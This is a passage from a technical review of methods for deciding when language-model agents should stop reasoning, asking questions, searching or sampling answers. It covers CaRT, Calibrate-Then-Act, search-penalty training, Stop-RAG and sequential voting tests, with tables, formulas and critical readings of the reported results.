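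Changing a single reasoning step often makes no difference to the answer, so the contrasting case in each pair is instead an earlier checkpoint of the same trace, with a longer run of steps removed. The "continue" version is therefore always shorter than the "terminate" version. The model can learn from these pairs what a less complete solution looks like, but it could also learn to use length to decide when to stop.

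Unlike the medical labels, the mathematics labels are based on comparing stopping with continuing, which makes them similar to the rule that compares the Now and End predictions in BELT. But they treat ties differently from a rule that penalizes token use. If a model is right 90% of the time whether it stops or continues, the label is "continue", although stopping would save tokens without reducing accuracy.

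### The medical and mathematics experiments

According to the main text, the medical experiment used 1,233 training problems, 100 test problems of the same kind, and 200 dermatology problems to test the model on unfamiliar cases. The appendix lists 1,133, 121 and 93 after filtering for medium difficulty. A problem passed the filter if a diagnosing model succeeded at least 20% of the time with the full case description and less than 40% of the time with only the first symptoms.

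In the test, one 3-billion-parameter model asked 20 questions in each conversation, and the CaRT model, a separate model of the same size, decided when to stop. Liu and colleagues compared the CaRT model's success rate with the rate from always stopping at its average stopping point, so that asking more questions could not explain a higher score.

CaRT beat this static budget by more than any other method in the comparison did. The untrained model and the one with ordinary fine-tuning did about as well as the static budget. On the dermatology cases, CaRT's advantage was smaller, and the untrained and fine-tuned models did worse than the static budget.

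The optimal termination rate is the share of conversations in which the model stops exactly at the first reply that raises success by at least 50 points. CaRT had the highest rate, but the rate covers only the 51 conversations with such a reply, so each one changes it by about two percentage points. The word "optimal" is also too strong. If success rises from 10% to 60% at one reply and would reach 95% two questions later, stopping at 60% counts as optimal, regardless of how much effort the two questions would take.

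On the AIME 2025 mathematics problems, CaRT was right more often than both the untrained model and the model given ordinary fine-tuning, and it used fewer tokens. The test used three training runs and 16 evaluations.

Neither experiment tests whether the model can recognize a hopeless case. Liu and colleagues removed every medical conversation in which the success rate stayed below 10% throughout. That was about half of the conversations, based on the appendix's counts and the five conversations generated per problem. In deployment, such cases would not be identified in advance. CaRL, a method from *Knowing When to Quit: Diagnosing and Training LLMs to Abort Futile Reasoning* (2026), instead converts failed reasoning attempts into training examples of refusing, and it gives a refusal a higher reward than an invented answer.

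### What the pairs add and what the reasons add

Liu and colleagues removed one ingredient at a time. On the medical task, the contrasting pairs mattered most, and the reasons gave a smaller, consistent improvement. The ordinary fine-tuning they used for comparison had the same number of examples and balance of labels, so neither explains the difference. On mathematics, removing either ingredient lowered success relative to a static budget, and without the pairs, Qwen3-1.7B did worse than that budget. Liu and colleagues suggest that this model's longer traces make the right stopping point harder to learn.

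They also looked at what the models had learned internally. They took the 51 test conversations with a decisive reply and made a contrasting version of each, giving 102 in total. First they counted how often each model made the right decision. Then they trained a simple classifier on 70% of the models' internal activations to predict the right decision, and tested it on the rest.

The third column below follows from the second and is the rate of stopping when the decisive reply is present minus the rate when it is absent. A rule that stops based only on the number of exchanges would score zero.

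| Model | Right decisions | Difference in stopping rate | Right predictions from activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 56.7% | 13 points | 58.1% |
| Pairs only | 84.9% | 70 points | 64.5% |
| Pairs and reasons | 66.3% | 33 points | 77.4% |

The second row is good evidence for the pairs. Since length is the same within a pair, a model that scores 84.9% must be responding to what the patient said. The table doesn't include ordinary fine-tuning, so it can't show how much a model trained that way relied on a shortcut.

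The evidence that written reasons help is mixed. Adding them lowered the share of right decisions by 19 points, but Liu and colleagues point to the last column and argue that reasons give the model a more general internal representation, while the pairs-only version overfits in its final layer. However, the classifier's test set had only about 31 conversations, so the gap between 64.5% and 77.4% is four conversations, and the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. In use, the model also decides with its own final layer, not with the classifier. A simpler explanation is that writing a reason makes the model less likely to react to a single reply, which would fit the smoother curves in the three example conversations.

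### Written reasons in place of a value estimate

Liu and colleagues call the written reasons a "verbalized" value function. The idea is that a model can compare stopping with continuing by writing down what it knows and what it still lacks, without calculating a continuation value.

The training data gives only partial support for this view. GPT-4o writes each reason after seeing the decision, so the reason explains a label that came from the diagnosing model. The sample reason on the project page from Liu and colleagues bases the diagnosis of a panic attack partly on "the absence of cardiac risk factors", although nobody in the sample conversation asks about them. Its conclusion is that there is enough information, with nothing about what another question might reveal. The page presents the reason and the conversation as illustrations, so this example may not be typical, but it shows how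 a reason can sound convincing without including an estimate of the value of continuing.

Liu and colleagues also compared written reasons with stated confidence by training models to write their chance of a right diagnosis, such as 30%, before deciding. One version used no pairs or reasons and stopped once its stated confidence reached 80%. Stating confidence helped slightly when the training had no written reasons, but made no significant difference to the full method. Liu and colleagues conclude that CaRT already captures what confidence would add. But confidence only covers the current answer, so a prediction of how much another question would improve the diagnosis would be a better comparison. They leave explicit value estimates to future work.

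### Labels without a price

The formal objective for CaRT includes the discount factor γ. Liu and colleagues state that training on their examples effectively optimizes this objective, but γ is not used to make the labels. A medical label depends on the success rate at a checkpoint, and a mathematics label depends on the difference between two success rates.

The same is true of the reinforcement learning they tried after fine-tuning. The model gets +1 for stopping when success is at least 50% and for continuing when it is lower, and −1 otherwise. This reward applies a fixed threshold to correctness, the kind of rule Ehab and colleagues showed can lose almost everything.

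Suppose the success rate is 55% and one more question would raise it to 90%. With γ = 0.9, asking is worth 0.81, so the policy should ask. With γ = 0.6, asking is worth 0.54, so it should stop. The reward favors stopping at either value of γ. If the success rate is 45% and no further question can help, the policy should stop under any discount, but the reward favors asking until the conversation ends.

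Reinforcement learning made the medical conversations longer, although the model still performed strongly. On mathematics, it made the reasoning slightly longer without improving accuracy. Liu and colleagues don't explain this, but the reason may be that the reward doesn't penalize extra questions and scores each decision separately. They used the same dataset for reinforcement learning, and if 80% of its cases were still "continue", a model that never stopped would receive an average reward of 0.6 out of a possible 1.

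Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. *KARL* (2026) reports that, as training went on, agents learning to search collections of documents made fewer searches after finding all the evidence. Some extra searching remained. In one run, the agent had the right answer at step 7 and made more than ten further searches. Some runs were also shorter because the agent gave up too early on hard questions.

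CaRT doesn't account for the burden of asking questions, which matters for the uses its developers have in mind. Liu and Gottron's *Optimal Termination in LLM-Based Decision Support* describes agents that settle policy priorities with health officials before allocating resources in maternal health programs. The right number of questions there depends on how busy the officials are and how much harm a wrong allocation would do. CaRT has no setting for either, whereas another method, Calibrate-Then-Act, gives the agent its odds of being right and the penalty for a search.

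CaRT also treats the questioner as fixed. The value of continuing depends on how good the next questions will be, so a model that asks better questions should sometimes continue where a weaker one should stop. In the medical experiment, GPT-4o asked the questions in the training conversations, and a much smaller model asked them in the test. The stopping policy may therefore have learned to stop at points suited to better questions than those in the test. Liu and colleagues trained two small policies, with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, and larger models may need less help to identify a decisive fact.

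### Later tests with coding and search agents

Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) later tested the argument about length more closely, on a larger model, in *Done, But Still Working*. Coding agents often keep working after their own tests pass, so the researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B to submit its work once the tests had passed twice on the same version of the code. They cut 215 of the model's own runs at that point and added a fixed submission message. Another 896 examples showed the model continuing from earlier points. Over six training runs, the model cost 30% less to run on new tasks and solved 1.2 percentage points fewer of them on average, with results ranging from 3.1 points fewer to 1.2 points more.

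They also trained versions with different stop labels:

| Stop labels | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Cost rose by 9% |
| At random earlier points | The model solved only 2.2% of tasks |
| At a time taken from another run, away from a passing test | The model solved 14.6 points fewer tasks than with the correct labels |

The last row is most relevant to CaRT. Its labels came at realistic times but had no connection to the evidence, and the model learned to stop too soon. The exact size of the loss is uncertain because Yang and colleagues scored these comparisons before correcting how they recorded code changes, and that correction moved some models' results by up to 7 points.

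The experiment also suggests that constructed pairs and written reasons aren't always necessary. The model learned from its own runs and a fixed message, and in the same agent software it differed from the rule in at most 2.2% of recorded runs. But the signal was easy to find because a passing test appears in the text, and a decisive symptom is harder to recognize.

Yang and colleagues also tried labels that include a price. At each passing test k, they calculated

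```
A_k = v · (Q_k − Q_T) + cost_T − cost_k
```

Here Q is 1 if the code is right and 0 if not, T is the end of the run, and v is the value of a solved task. The label is "stop" if A_k is positive. Unlike CaRT's mathematics labels, these favor stopping when further work changes nothing. But v was so high that the cost never outweighed a difference in correctness. In about half of their runs, the models trained on these labels submitted code without any passing test. With correctness judged by hidden tests, the trained model saved 8.1% more than the one that learned the simple rule, but its solve rate was 3.7 percentage points lower. The label depends on what happens later in the run, which the model can't see when it decides.

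Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *To Search or Not to Search*, compare what happens when a search agent stops and when it continues from the same point, then train it to prefer the better choice. CaRT's medical pairs vary the situation rather than the decision.

### Tests of written reasons

In *JET* (Just-Enough Exploration Tuning, unrelated to Just-Enough Thinking), Choi, Han and Lee (2026) tested written reasons on agents that answer questions about large collections of code. They forced an answer after every step of a recorded run, had another model grade each answer, and cut the run at the earliest step with the highest score. A stronger model then wrote a short message naming the files examined so far and stating that they were enough. In training, the words of this message counted five times as much as the rest of the text.

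Two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Ministral, made 11–33% fewer tool calls after training on their own runs, cut short with a reason for stopping added. Their scores stayed within about one point of the originals. Cutting the runs without adding a reason worked almost as well for Qwen3, with 26–31% fewer calls, but hardly changed the number for Ministral. Adding the reason at normal weight also made little difference for Ministral, and its calls fell only as Choi and colleagues increased the weight. The emphasis on the decision to stop may therefore matter more than the explanation, but they didn't try giving extra weight to a stop without a reason. Each result also comes from a single training run.

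Where the runs were cut also mattered. Cutting every run halfway instead led Ministral to make 54% fewer calls, but its score fell from 35.8 to 29.7 out of 50. Cutting at the best-scoring step, like CaRT's labeling, doesn't penalize extra steps, so a tiny improvement after 20 more calls moves the cut to the later step.

Without training, what an agent writes about its evidence may have little effect on when it stops. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave agents a search tool that sometimes returned irrelevant text. The agents called a failing tool's results useless 97–100% of the time, but after five such judgments in a row, five of the seven agents then answered at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered one of 284 questions at that point, although it got 114 right when forced to answer.

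Zhang and colleagues compared decisions at the same step to test whether the agents were responding to evidence or to time. They took the rate of stopping when every result had been useless and subtracted the rate when an earlier result had been useful. The difference is zero for an agent that considers only how many steps it has taken. For four open models without extra instructions, it ranged from −0.11 to −0.02. Showing three of them a running count of the results they had judged useless didn't make it positive. When the surrounding program forced an answer after five useless results in a row, the difference rose to between 0.33 and 0.37, and the agents answered more questions correctly.

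None of these agents had CaRT's training, which rewards a model for following a reason with the matching decision, but the results show that an accurate written judgment isn't enough by itself. A direct test of CaRT would replace the reason with one for the opposite decision and check whether the model's decision changes.

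## The view that an agent needs its odds and the price of a search

CaRT trains a model to write down what information it has and what it lacks, but not how likely its answer is to be right or how much another question would cost. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) put both numbers in the prompt and leave the decision to the model's reasoning.

Ding and colleagues argue that many agents follow fixed habits. The coding agent SWE-agent, for example, starts by reading through the existing code. Whether such a step is worthwhile depends on the agent's chance of succeeding without it and on the resources the step uses. The researchers think reasoning models can already weigh these two factors but lack a good estimate of their chance of success.

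In their method, a separate estimator first works out the odds for the task, such as the chance that the model can answer a question from memory. The prompt then gives the model these odds and the discount for each action, and the model reasons about what to do. Developers can use an existing model as is or train it further with GRPO on the discounted reward.

### When a search is worth its price

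In the simplest task, the model answers a factual question and may search once before it does. A right answer earns 1 without a search and γ after one. If p_direct is the chance of being right from memory and p_search is the chance after a search, the model should search when

```
γ · p_search  ≥  p_direct
```

This is the Bellman comparison with one step left. Ding and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on 1,000 questions about little-known facts from PopQA. The model was right 22.6% of the time when it never searched and 57.8% when it always did. For a question with these average odds, the break-even γ is 0.226/0.578, or about 0.39. Answering from memory is worth 0.226, so the model should search at γ = 0.5, where searching is worth 0.289, and answer from memory at γ = 0.3, where searching is worth 0.173.

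Questions differ, so the model needs an estimate of p_direct for each one. Ding and colleagues prompt the model to state its confidence, then correct it with isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from stated confidence to actual accuracy on separate questions. Before correction, stated confidence differed from actual accuracy by 61.8 percentage points on average. Since accuracy was near 23%, this suggests that stated confidence was typically about 84%. The correction reduced the average error to 2.9 points.

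Estimates with a small average error can still be useless for choosing between questions. An estimator that gave every question a 22.6% chance would also be well calibrated, but it wouldn't show which questions the model could answer correctly. Ding and colleagues do use a single average for p_search, so questions whose answers are hard to find get the same figure as easy ones.

In the test, γ took a random value between 0.1 and 0.65 for each question. The agents in the last three rows all had the values of γ and p_search, but only the last also had an estimate of p_direct.

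| Policy | Searched | Accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Always search | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Agent without reasoning | 97.7% | 61.9% | 0.244 |
| Agent with reasoning | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| Agent with reasoning and stated odds | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

When the agent was given the odds, it searched often if the price of a search was low and rarely if it was high, and its choices followed the rule more closely than the other agents' did. Without the odds, it responded only weakly to the price. It tended to answer if it could produce a plausible candidate and to search otherwise.

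The gain in reward is small, though. Ding and colleagues report no significance test for this task, and each average probably has a standard error of about 0.01, as large as the gain. The reasoning agent also did fairly well without the odds. Searching whenever γ exceeded 0.39, whatever the question, would earn about 0.26, so an agent that earns 0.283 must already distinguish to some extent between questions it can answer without searching and those it can't.

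### Pandora's Box

Ding and colleagues use a second task to check whether a model can reason correctly from exact odds. The task is a version of Pandora's Box, a search problem that the economist Martin Weitzman analyzed in 1979. One of several boxes contains a prize worth 1, and each box has a known probability of containing it. The agent can check a box, which multiplies its final reward by γ, or commit to a box and end the game.

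Let q be the probability of the likeliest box, and let V_rest be the value of the game that remains if that box turns out to be empty. The value of the game is

```
V = max{ q,  γ · [ q + (1 − q) · V_rest ] }
```

The paper's algorithm and proof use this recursion, but its main text gives a shorter rule that conflicts with them, which is to commit if q is greater than γ and otherwise check the most likely box. Suppose three boxes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and γ is 0.6. The short rule checks the first box because 0.5 is below 0.6. Committing to that box earns 0.5 on average. If the agent checks it and finds it empty, the other two boxes have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the remaining game is worth 0.6. Checking the first box is worth 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.48, and checking another box first is worth no more, so the agent should commit to the first box.

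The short rule values a check at γ, which assumes the agent will always know where the prize is afterward. This is true with two boxes, because checking one shows which box has the prize. With more boxes, the agent may still be unsure after a check, so the check can be worth less than γ. The short rule is right whenever it commits, but it sometimes checks when committing would be better. This error doesn't affect the results, because Ding and colleagues scored the model against the full algorithm.

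Qwen3-8B played 100 games with three boxes.

| Agent | Games played optimally | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No odds, no reasoning | 11% | 0.441 |
| No odds, reasoning | 23% | 0.476 |
| Stated odds, no reasoning | 20% | 0.436 |
| Stated odds, reasoning | 94% | 0.625 |
| Optimal policy | 100% | 0.649 |

The rise from 23% to 94% is weak evidence of the model's ability to decide, because without the odds it can't know which box is most likely and can match the optimal policy only by luck. In one published example, the model made a sensible choice given what it knew. It assumed that all three boxes were equally likely, calculated that an immediate guess was worth more than a check, and guessed.

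The difference between 20% and 94% is more informative, because both agents had the odds. In a game with probabilities of 0.04, 0.68 and 0.28 and a γ of 0.2, the agent without reasoning checked the 4% box and then the 68% box, which left it with at most 0.04 to win. The reasoning agent calculated that a check was worth 0.192 and an immediate guess was worth 0.68, so it guessed. A model of this size can therefore solve the problem from exact numbers, but only if it reasons before acting.

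### The test-first habit

In the third task, the agent answers a question about a data file without knowing the file's format. It has to get three settings right: the character that separates columns, the quotation mark, and whether to skip the first row. The agent can run a unit test, which reveals one setting with certainty, or run the code, which tries all three at once.

Each unit test multiplies the reward by d, a random number between 0.5 and 1, and each run of the code multiplies it by d^ρ. At ρ = 4, one run reduces the reward as much as four tests do. The file's name gives hints about the format, such as "_eu" for semicolons between columns. Ding and colleagues trained a small classifier on 1,400 examples to estimate the odds of each format setting from the file's name. The classifier's top choice for a setting is right about 67% of the time, which is close to the best possible because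 they drew the formats at random.

If the three settings are independent, the most likely combination works about 30% of the time. The second and third columns below show the expected reward of two simple plans, based on this figure and d = 0.75. The last column shows the measured gain from giving stated odds to an agent trained on the discounted reward.

| ρ | Test all three settings, then run | Run first, test only after a failure | Measured gain from stated odds |
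|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.365 | 0.482 | 0.022 |
| 1 | 0.316 | 0.392 | 0.012 |
| 2 | 0.237 | 0.263 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 0.133 | 0.125 | −0.001 |

Running code before testing is the better plan unless the penalty for each run is very large. But neither the untrained agent nor the agent trained on reward alone ever did so, whatever the penalty. Agents that were told the odds sometimes ran code first, and they became more cautious as the penalty increased.

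Stating the odds raised the untrained agent's average reward from 0.229 to 0.240 and the trained agent's from 0.259 to 0.268. Reward training without stated odds added 0.030, about three times the gain from stating the odds to either agent. For the trained agent, the gain from the odds was statistically significant only at the two lowest values of ρ.

Ding and colleagues also tried a fixed plan that used the classifier's predictions and always ran the code first. The trained agent with stated odds did significantly better than this plan only at ρ = 4, where always testing first worked as well as the agent. A short program that chose between the two plans based on ρ would therefore have nearly matched the agent's results.

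Ding and colleagues conclude that reward training by itself doesn't teach an agent to adapt to its environment. A narrower explanation is that this model never ran code first, so training had no examples of the better behavior to reinforce. Han and colleagues described the same obstacle for short answers. The comparison also favors the stated odds because the classifier learned directly from the correct formats, while the agent had to infer them from test results and rewards.

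The odds have to be fairly accurate to help at all. Ding and colleagues replaced the classifier's predictions with worse ones:

| Stated odds | Accuracy of the likeliest option | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 67% | 0.269 |
| Classifier with 40% of predictions scrambled | 52% | 0.251 |
| Every option equally likely | 46% | 0.251 |
| Wrong options stated at 95% | 33% | 0.203 |

They describe the decline as smooth and the method as tolerant of errors. But the agent trained without odds earned 0.259, more than the agents with scrambled or uninformative odds. The agent with confidently wrong odds earned 0.056 less than the one with none. This matters for open-ended work, where a developer may have no past tasks to learn the odds from.

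### A price on every search during training

The main alternative is to penalize searches during training and let the model learn its own odds of answering correctly, so nobody has to determine beforehand which questions it can answer. In *Pay-Per-Search Models are Abstention Models*, Gul, Cardie and Goyal (2025) first fine-tune the model on examples with varying numbers of searches. They then apply reinforcement learning, rewarding right answers and subtracting from the reward for each search.

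Training with a strict penalty for searching led the model to search selectively. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, it answered 29% of questions from memory and got 60% of those right. In another run, a model that had stopped searching altogether got only 27% of all the questions right, so the selective model must have been answering from memory on questions it was likely to get right.

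Gul and colleagues then removed the search tool and counted each request for a search as "I don't know". On HotpotQA, the model asked to search on 91% of the questions it couldn't answer from memory and 31% of those it could. A model trained directly on which questions it could answer did better, abstaining on 86% of those it couldn't answer and 12% of those it could. But the first model had learned much of this distinction as a by-product of training that penalized searches. This weakens the case for a separate estimator, which Ding and colleagues support by arguing that end-to-end training doesn't easily teach a model its own odds of being right.

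The size of the search penalty affects what the model learns. On Natural Questions, a set of simpler factual questions, the model trained with a lenient penalty searched once on nearly every question. With the strict penalty, it answered 36% of the questions from memory, and overall accuracy fell by 2.5 points.

This kind of training can easily go wrong. Without the initial fine-tuning, the model stopped searching entirely on two of the three datasets under the strict search penalty. Training also failed when Gul and colleagues replaced the search engine with a helper that always gave the right answer. In every run, the model ended up asking for help on every question, although it would have earned a higher reward by answering the ones it knew itself. Gul and colleagues explain that always asking is easy to learn and earns high rewards early in training, when the model is often wrong. The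 model learned to search selectively only when search results were unreliable.

### Searching too long and stopping too soon

Reward training encourages unnecessary searches when searching carries no penalty. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) rewarded a search agent only for correct answers. By step 50, it searched on almost every question. Later in training, about half of its searches came after it had found enough evidence.

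A fixed penalty for each search caused the opposite problem, making the agent skip searches it needed. Its accuracy fell below that of the agent without a penalty, and training collapsed around step 250. A fixed penalty works poorly partly because the right amount of searching changes as the model learns. The share of questions the model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

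Tang and colleagues therefore adjust the penalty to the question. During training, the model attempts each question several times with search and several times without, and the results determine the penalty:

- If enough attempts without search succeed, every search counts against the agent.
- If only attempts with search succeed, the penalty applies to searches beyond the smallest number used in any successful attempt.
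- If the attempts don't settle the matter, there is no penalty.

The penalty applies only to fully correct answers, and only after accuracy has stopped improving. Using the smallest number of searches from any successful attempt is a little risky, because an attempt with few searches may have just guessed correctly.

On seven sets of questions, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 48.7% accuracy with 0.97 searches per question. The most accurate competing method, HiPRAG, reached 49.8% with 2.19 searches. The extra searches are worthwhile only if each costs less than about 0.9% of what a right answer is worth.

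An agent can also search too long in some cases and stop too soon in others. Zhang and colleagues tested Search-R1, which was trained on right answers with no penalty for searching, on a search tool that returned only irrelevant text. The agent used up its budget on 45% of questions, but on 27% it answered from memory after one or two searches. It was no more likely to stop after a longer run of failures than after a shorter one at the same step. A single search penalty would be a poor remedy for this agent, because raising it would discourage both useless searches and the persistence that helps when a tool starts working again.

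### A learned value of further retrieval

A developer can also directly estimate the value of continuing, without changing the model that answers. *Stop-RAG* (Park, Cho and Lee, 2025) trains a small separate network for systems that repeatedly retrieve documents before answering. The network uses the question and the documents found so far to predict the answer's quality if the system stops and if it continues.

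To produce training data, the system retrieves documents ten times for each question and writes eight answers after each round. The average score of those answers is the value of stopping there. The value of continuing is based on the best score at any later round, which training gradually mixes with the network's own predictions.

Taking the best later score overstates the value of continuing. Suppose the answer after each of two later rounds has an independent 50% chance of being right, and the network can't predict which will be. At least one is right 75% of the time, but a policy that chooses a round in advance is right 50% of the time. Mixing in the network's predictions reduces this bias. Park and colleagues also stop only when the predicted advantage of stopping passes a threshold chosen on separate questions, which can correct some of the remaining bias.

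The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one in the paper's own retrieval system. MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA are two more sets of questions that each require several facts to answer.

| Stopping rule | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ten rounds | 34.5% | 51.0% | 64.9% |
| Model decides when prompted | 34.2% | 51.4% | 64.9% |
| Stop-RAG | 36.8% | 52.4% | 68.2% |

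Stop-RAG used 8.6 rounds on MuSiQue, compared with 7.6 for the prompted model. On 2WikiMultihopQA the two used almost the same number, 5.1 and 5.0, but Stop-RAG scored more than three points higher because it stopped at better points in the search.

The gains were much smaller with CoRAG, a retrieval system whose answering model was trained for this kind of loop. Accuracy rose by 0.6 points on MuSiQue and 0.4 on 2WikiMultihopQA, and fell by 0.3 on HotpotQA. Park and colleagues suggest that irrelevant documents distract CoRAG's model less easily, so stopping early helps it less.

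They also trained a version that predicted only whether stopping or continuing was better, not by how much. It scored 33.3% on MuSiQue, below the fixed ten rounds. CaRT's labels have the same limitation because they treat small and large advantages alike.

Stop-RAG doesn't discount later rewards or penalize retrieval. It stops only because more documents can make the answer worse. A developer could subtract a retrieval penalty from its estimate of the value of continuing, but Park and colleagues didn't test this. The result would only be approximate, because the estimate is based on the best later round, regardless of how many rounds it takes to get there.

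### Whether training makes an agent sensitive to price

Gul and colleagues show that an agent can learn which questions need a search, but they trained each model under only one scheme for penalizing searches. Learning to search less when the penalty is higher is a separate ability. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) trained small models at three penalties for using outside computation. The penalty mainly determined how much computation each request used, but each penalty required a separate training run. As with length penalties, too high a penalty could make training discourage correct answers that used a lot of outside computation.

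The best evidence that one agent can learn to respond to different prices comes from Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-PO*. They put a "low" or "high" effort tag in the prompt and charge more for a tool call under the low tag. The reward is

```
R = value · [ 1 + 0.5 · tanh( s · (1 − u) ) ]
```

Here the value is 1 if the agent completes the task and less than 1/3 if it fails, with partial credit for evidence found. The cost u is the number of calls divided by a budget that Ye and colleagues set for each task before training, plus penalties for repeated calls and missing evidence. The steepness s is greater under the low tag. An agent that uses exactly its budget gets the same reward under both tags. Above the budget, each extra call initially reduces the reward more under the low tag.

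Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 models of three sizes and tested them with a low tag and a high tag on GAIA, a set of long tasks that require tools. In five of the six combinations of size and tag, the trained model succeeded more often than the untrained model and made fewer calls. In the sixth, it matched the untrained model's success rate with 58.6% fewer calls. On one task, the largest model made 15 calls before training and, after training, 3 with the low tag and 7 with the high tag. It was right each time. On four other sets of questions, the middle-sized model made fewer calls but was less accurate.

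This contradicts the broad claim that an agent's behavior still doesn't depend on price after reward training. The outcomes probably differ partly because an untrained agent already varies in how many calls it makes, so training can reinforce the attempts that make fewer. Each training group also mixed attempts at the same task under different tags. But the model learned only two levels of effort, and it cannot use an exact price.

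Stating the penalty for each call, without training the agents to use it, had little effect on most of the agents that Zhang and colleagues tested. They told the agents that each call would deduct 0.05 points, that a right answer would earn 1 point, and that they had eight actions. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters still mostly waited until the last action to answer, and they did no better than when the prompt gave only the eight-action limit. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered almost every question, regardless of the evidence.

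These agents were given a price for searching but not the odds. Zhang and colleagues separately asked some of them for their chances of success if they answered now and if they continued. Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 decision points where its own estimates favored answering. The open models ran without a reasoning mode in these tests, and Qwen3-8B without reasoning also failed to use the odds in Pandora's Box. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, since the numbers help only if the model does the calculation before it acts.

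Giving an agent the price at the time of use is still useful in practice. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) argues that tools and their prices change after training, so a policy trained in advance can't reliably adapt to them. The price of a search also includes the cost of reading the results as well as the fee. *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) puts the fee for a web search at half a cent and reports that retrieved text made up 51–68% of all the tokens its agents used. The agent doesn't know how long the retrieved documents are until the search is over.

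## The view that stopping is a statistical test on repeated answers

A developer can also ask the same question repeatedly, starting over each time, using the same model or a different one. After each complete answer, a program tallies the answers so far and decides whether to ask again. Because each answer comes from a fresh attempt, agreement among them should be better evidence than agreement within one trace.

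The statistician Abraham Wald published the basic stopping rule for this kind of problem in 1945, under the name sequential probability ratio test.

### Wald's test

Suppose the right answer is either yes or no, with equal chances beforehand, and the developer knows how often the model gives each answer in each case. Every new answer then adds its log-likelihood ratio to a running total:

```
L = Σ log[ P(answer | truth is yes) / P(answer | truth is no) ]

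stop when  L ≥ log((1 − α)/α)   or   L ≤ −log((1 − α)/α)
```

Here α is the chance of error the developer will accept. If the answers are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so the logarithms add.

If a model is right 80% of the time whether the true answer is yes or no, each "yes" adds log 4, or about 1.39, to the log-likelihood ratio, and each "no" subtracts the same amount. At 99% confidence the boundary is log 99, or about 4.60, so one answer must lead the other by four. Only the size of the lead matters, so a tally of 14 to 10 is as convincing as 4 to 0.

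| Required lead | Chance of being right | Average number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 94.1% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 98.5% | 4.8 |
| 4 | 99.6% | 6.6 |
| 5 | 99.9% | 8.3 |

A vote with a fixed number of answers needs 15 to do as well as a test that stops when one answer leads by four. The test needs fewer than half as many on average because it stops early when the first few answers agree.

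Wald's test uses a target error rate, while the Bellman recursion uses a penalty for each answer sampled, but choosing one implies a value for the other. Raising the required lead from three to four adds 1.15 points of accuracy and takes about 1.8 more answers, which is worthwhile if the penalty per answer is less than about 0.65% of the value of a right answer. Raising it to five is worthwhile only if the penalty is below about 0.17%. A developer who insists on 99% confidence from this model is in effect choosing a penalty between about 0.17% and 0.65%.

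### Adaptive voting and the value of a prior

Voting over repeated answers, known as self-consistency, originally used a fixed number of samples, often 40 or 64. *Let's Sample Step by Step* (2023) introduced a version that counts the votes after every answer and stops once the most common answer seems unlikely to be overtaken. This cut the number of samples by a factor of 3.3 on average. *ConSol* (2025) applied Wald's test directly to a model's answers.

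The 2023 method, adaptive voting, starts from a uniform prior, so it assumes nothing about how the model's answers are usually spread. It calculates the chance that the model really is more likely to give the leading answer than the runner-up. That chance is 75% after one answer, 97% after four identical answers and just over 99% after six.

Huang, Ma and Zhou (2026), in *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers*, replace the uniform prior with an informative one. They assume the developer knows the shape of the answer distribution, for example that the most common answer comes up 50% of the time and the next 20%, but not which answer has which probability. After each sample, they consider every way of matching the observed answers to these probabilities. They stop when the leading answer has a probability of at least 1 − δ of being the model's most common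 one.

The number of matchings grows factorially with the number of possible answers, so Huang and colleagues track only the counts of the top few answers and lump the rest together. They prove how many samples each version needs as δ approaches zero. With p₁ and p₂ for the probabilities of the two commonest answers, and D for the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how easily data can tell two distributions apart), the leading terms are

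```
top two counts:   log(1/δ) / [ (p₁ − p₂) · log(p₁/p₂) ]
top count only:   log(1/δ) / D(p₁ ‖ p₂)
no prior:         log(1/δ) / [ p₁·log(2p₁/(p₁+p₂)) + p₂·log(2p₂/(p₁+p₂)) ]
```

The first expression is also the rate of the exact calculation, so keeping two counts is no worse in the limit. The results below come from a simulation with eight possible answers, the 50% and 20% figures above, and a 99% target.

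| Rule | Average number of answers | Found the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive voting | 44.1 | 100.0% |
| Top count only | 22.4 | 99.5% |
| Top two counts | 18.1 | 99.2% |
| Exact calculation | 18.1 | 99.2% |

Much of the gap between 44 and 18 comes from adaptive voting overshooting its target. With the target lowered to 90%, adaptive voting found the most common answer 97.8% of the time with 16.7 samples. The top-two rule matched that rate with 14.4 samples, 14% fewer. The more dependable benefit of the prior is that the stated confidence matches how often the rule finds the most common answer. With a 70% target, adaptive voting stopped after a single answer, which was the most common one only half the time.

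A developer rarely knows the exact shape for a new question. Huang and colleagues therefore also tried a set of candidate shapes taken from other questions in the same dataset. They resampled from 40 recorded answers per question. These are the results for GPT-4o mini at a 99% target, with the share of questions answered correctly:

| Dataset | Prior from other questions | Adaptive voting |
|---|---|---|
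| GSM8K | 3.8 answers, 96.6% | 8.3 answers, 96.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 5.1 answers, 85.8% | 7.6 answers, 86.0% |
| DisambiguationQA | 14.2 answers, 77.9% | 12.6 answers, 78.7% |

At this target, the prior increased the number of samples for only one of the nine combinations of model and dataset, shown in the last row. Voting adds little to accuracy in the second row. With a 95% target, the rule always stopped after one answer there, and accuracy was still 85.5%.

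### Two models are nearly enough

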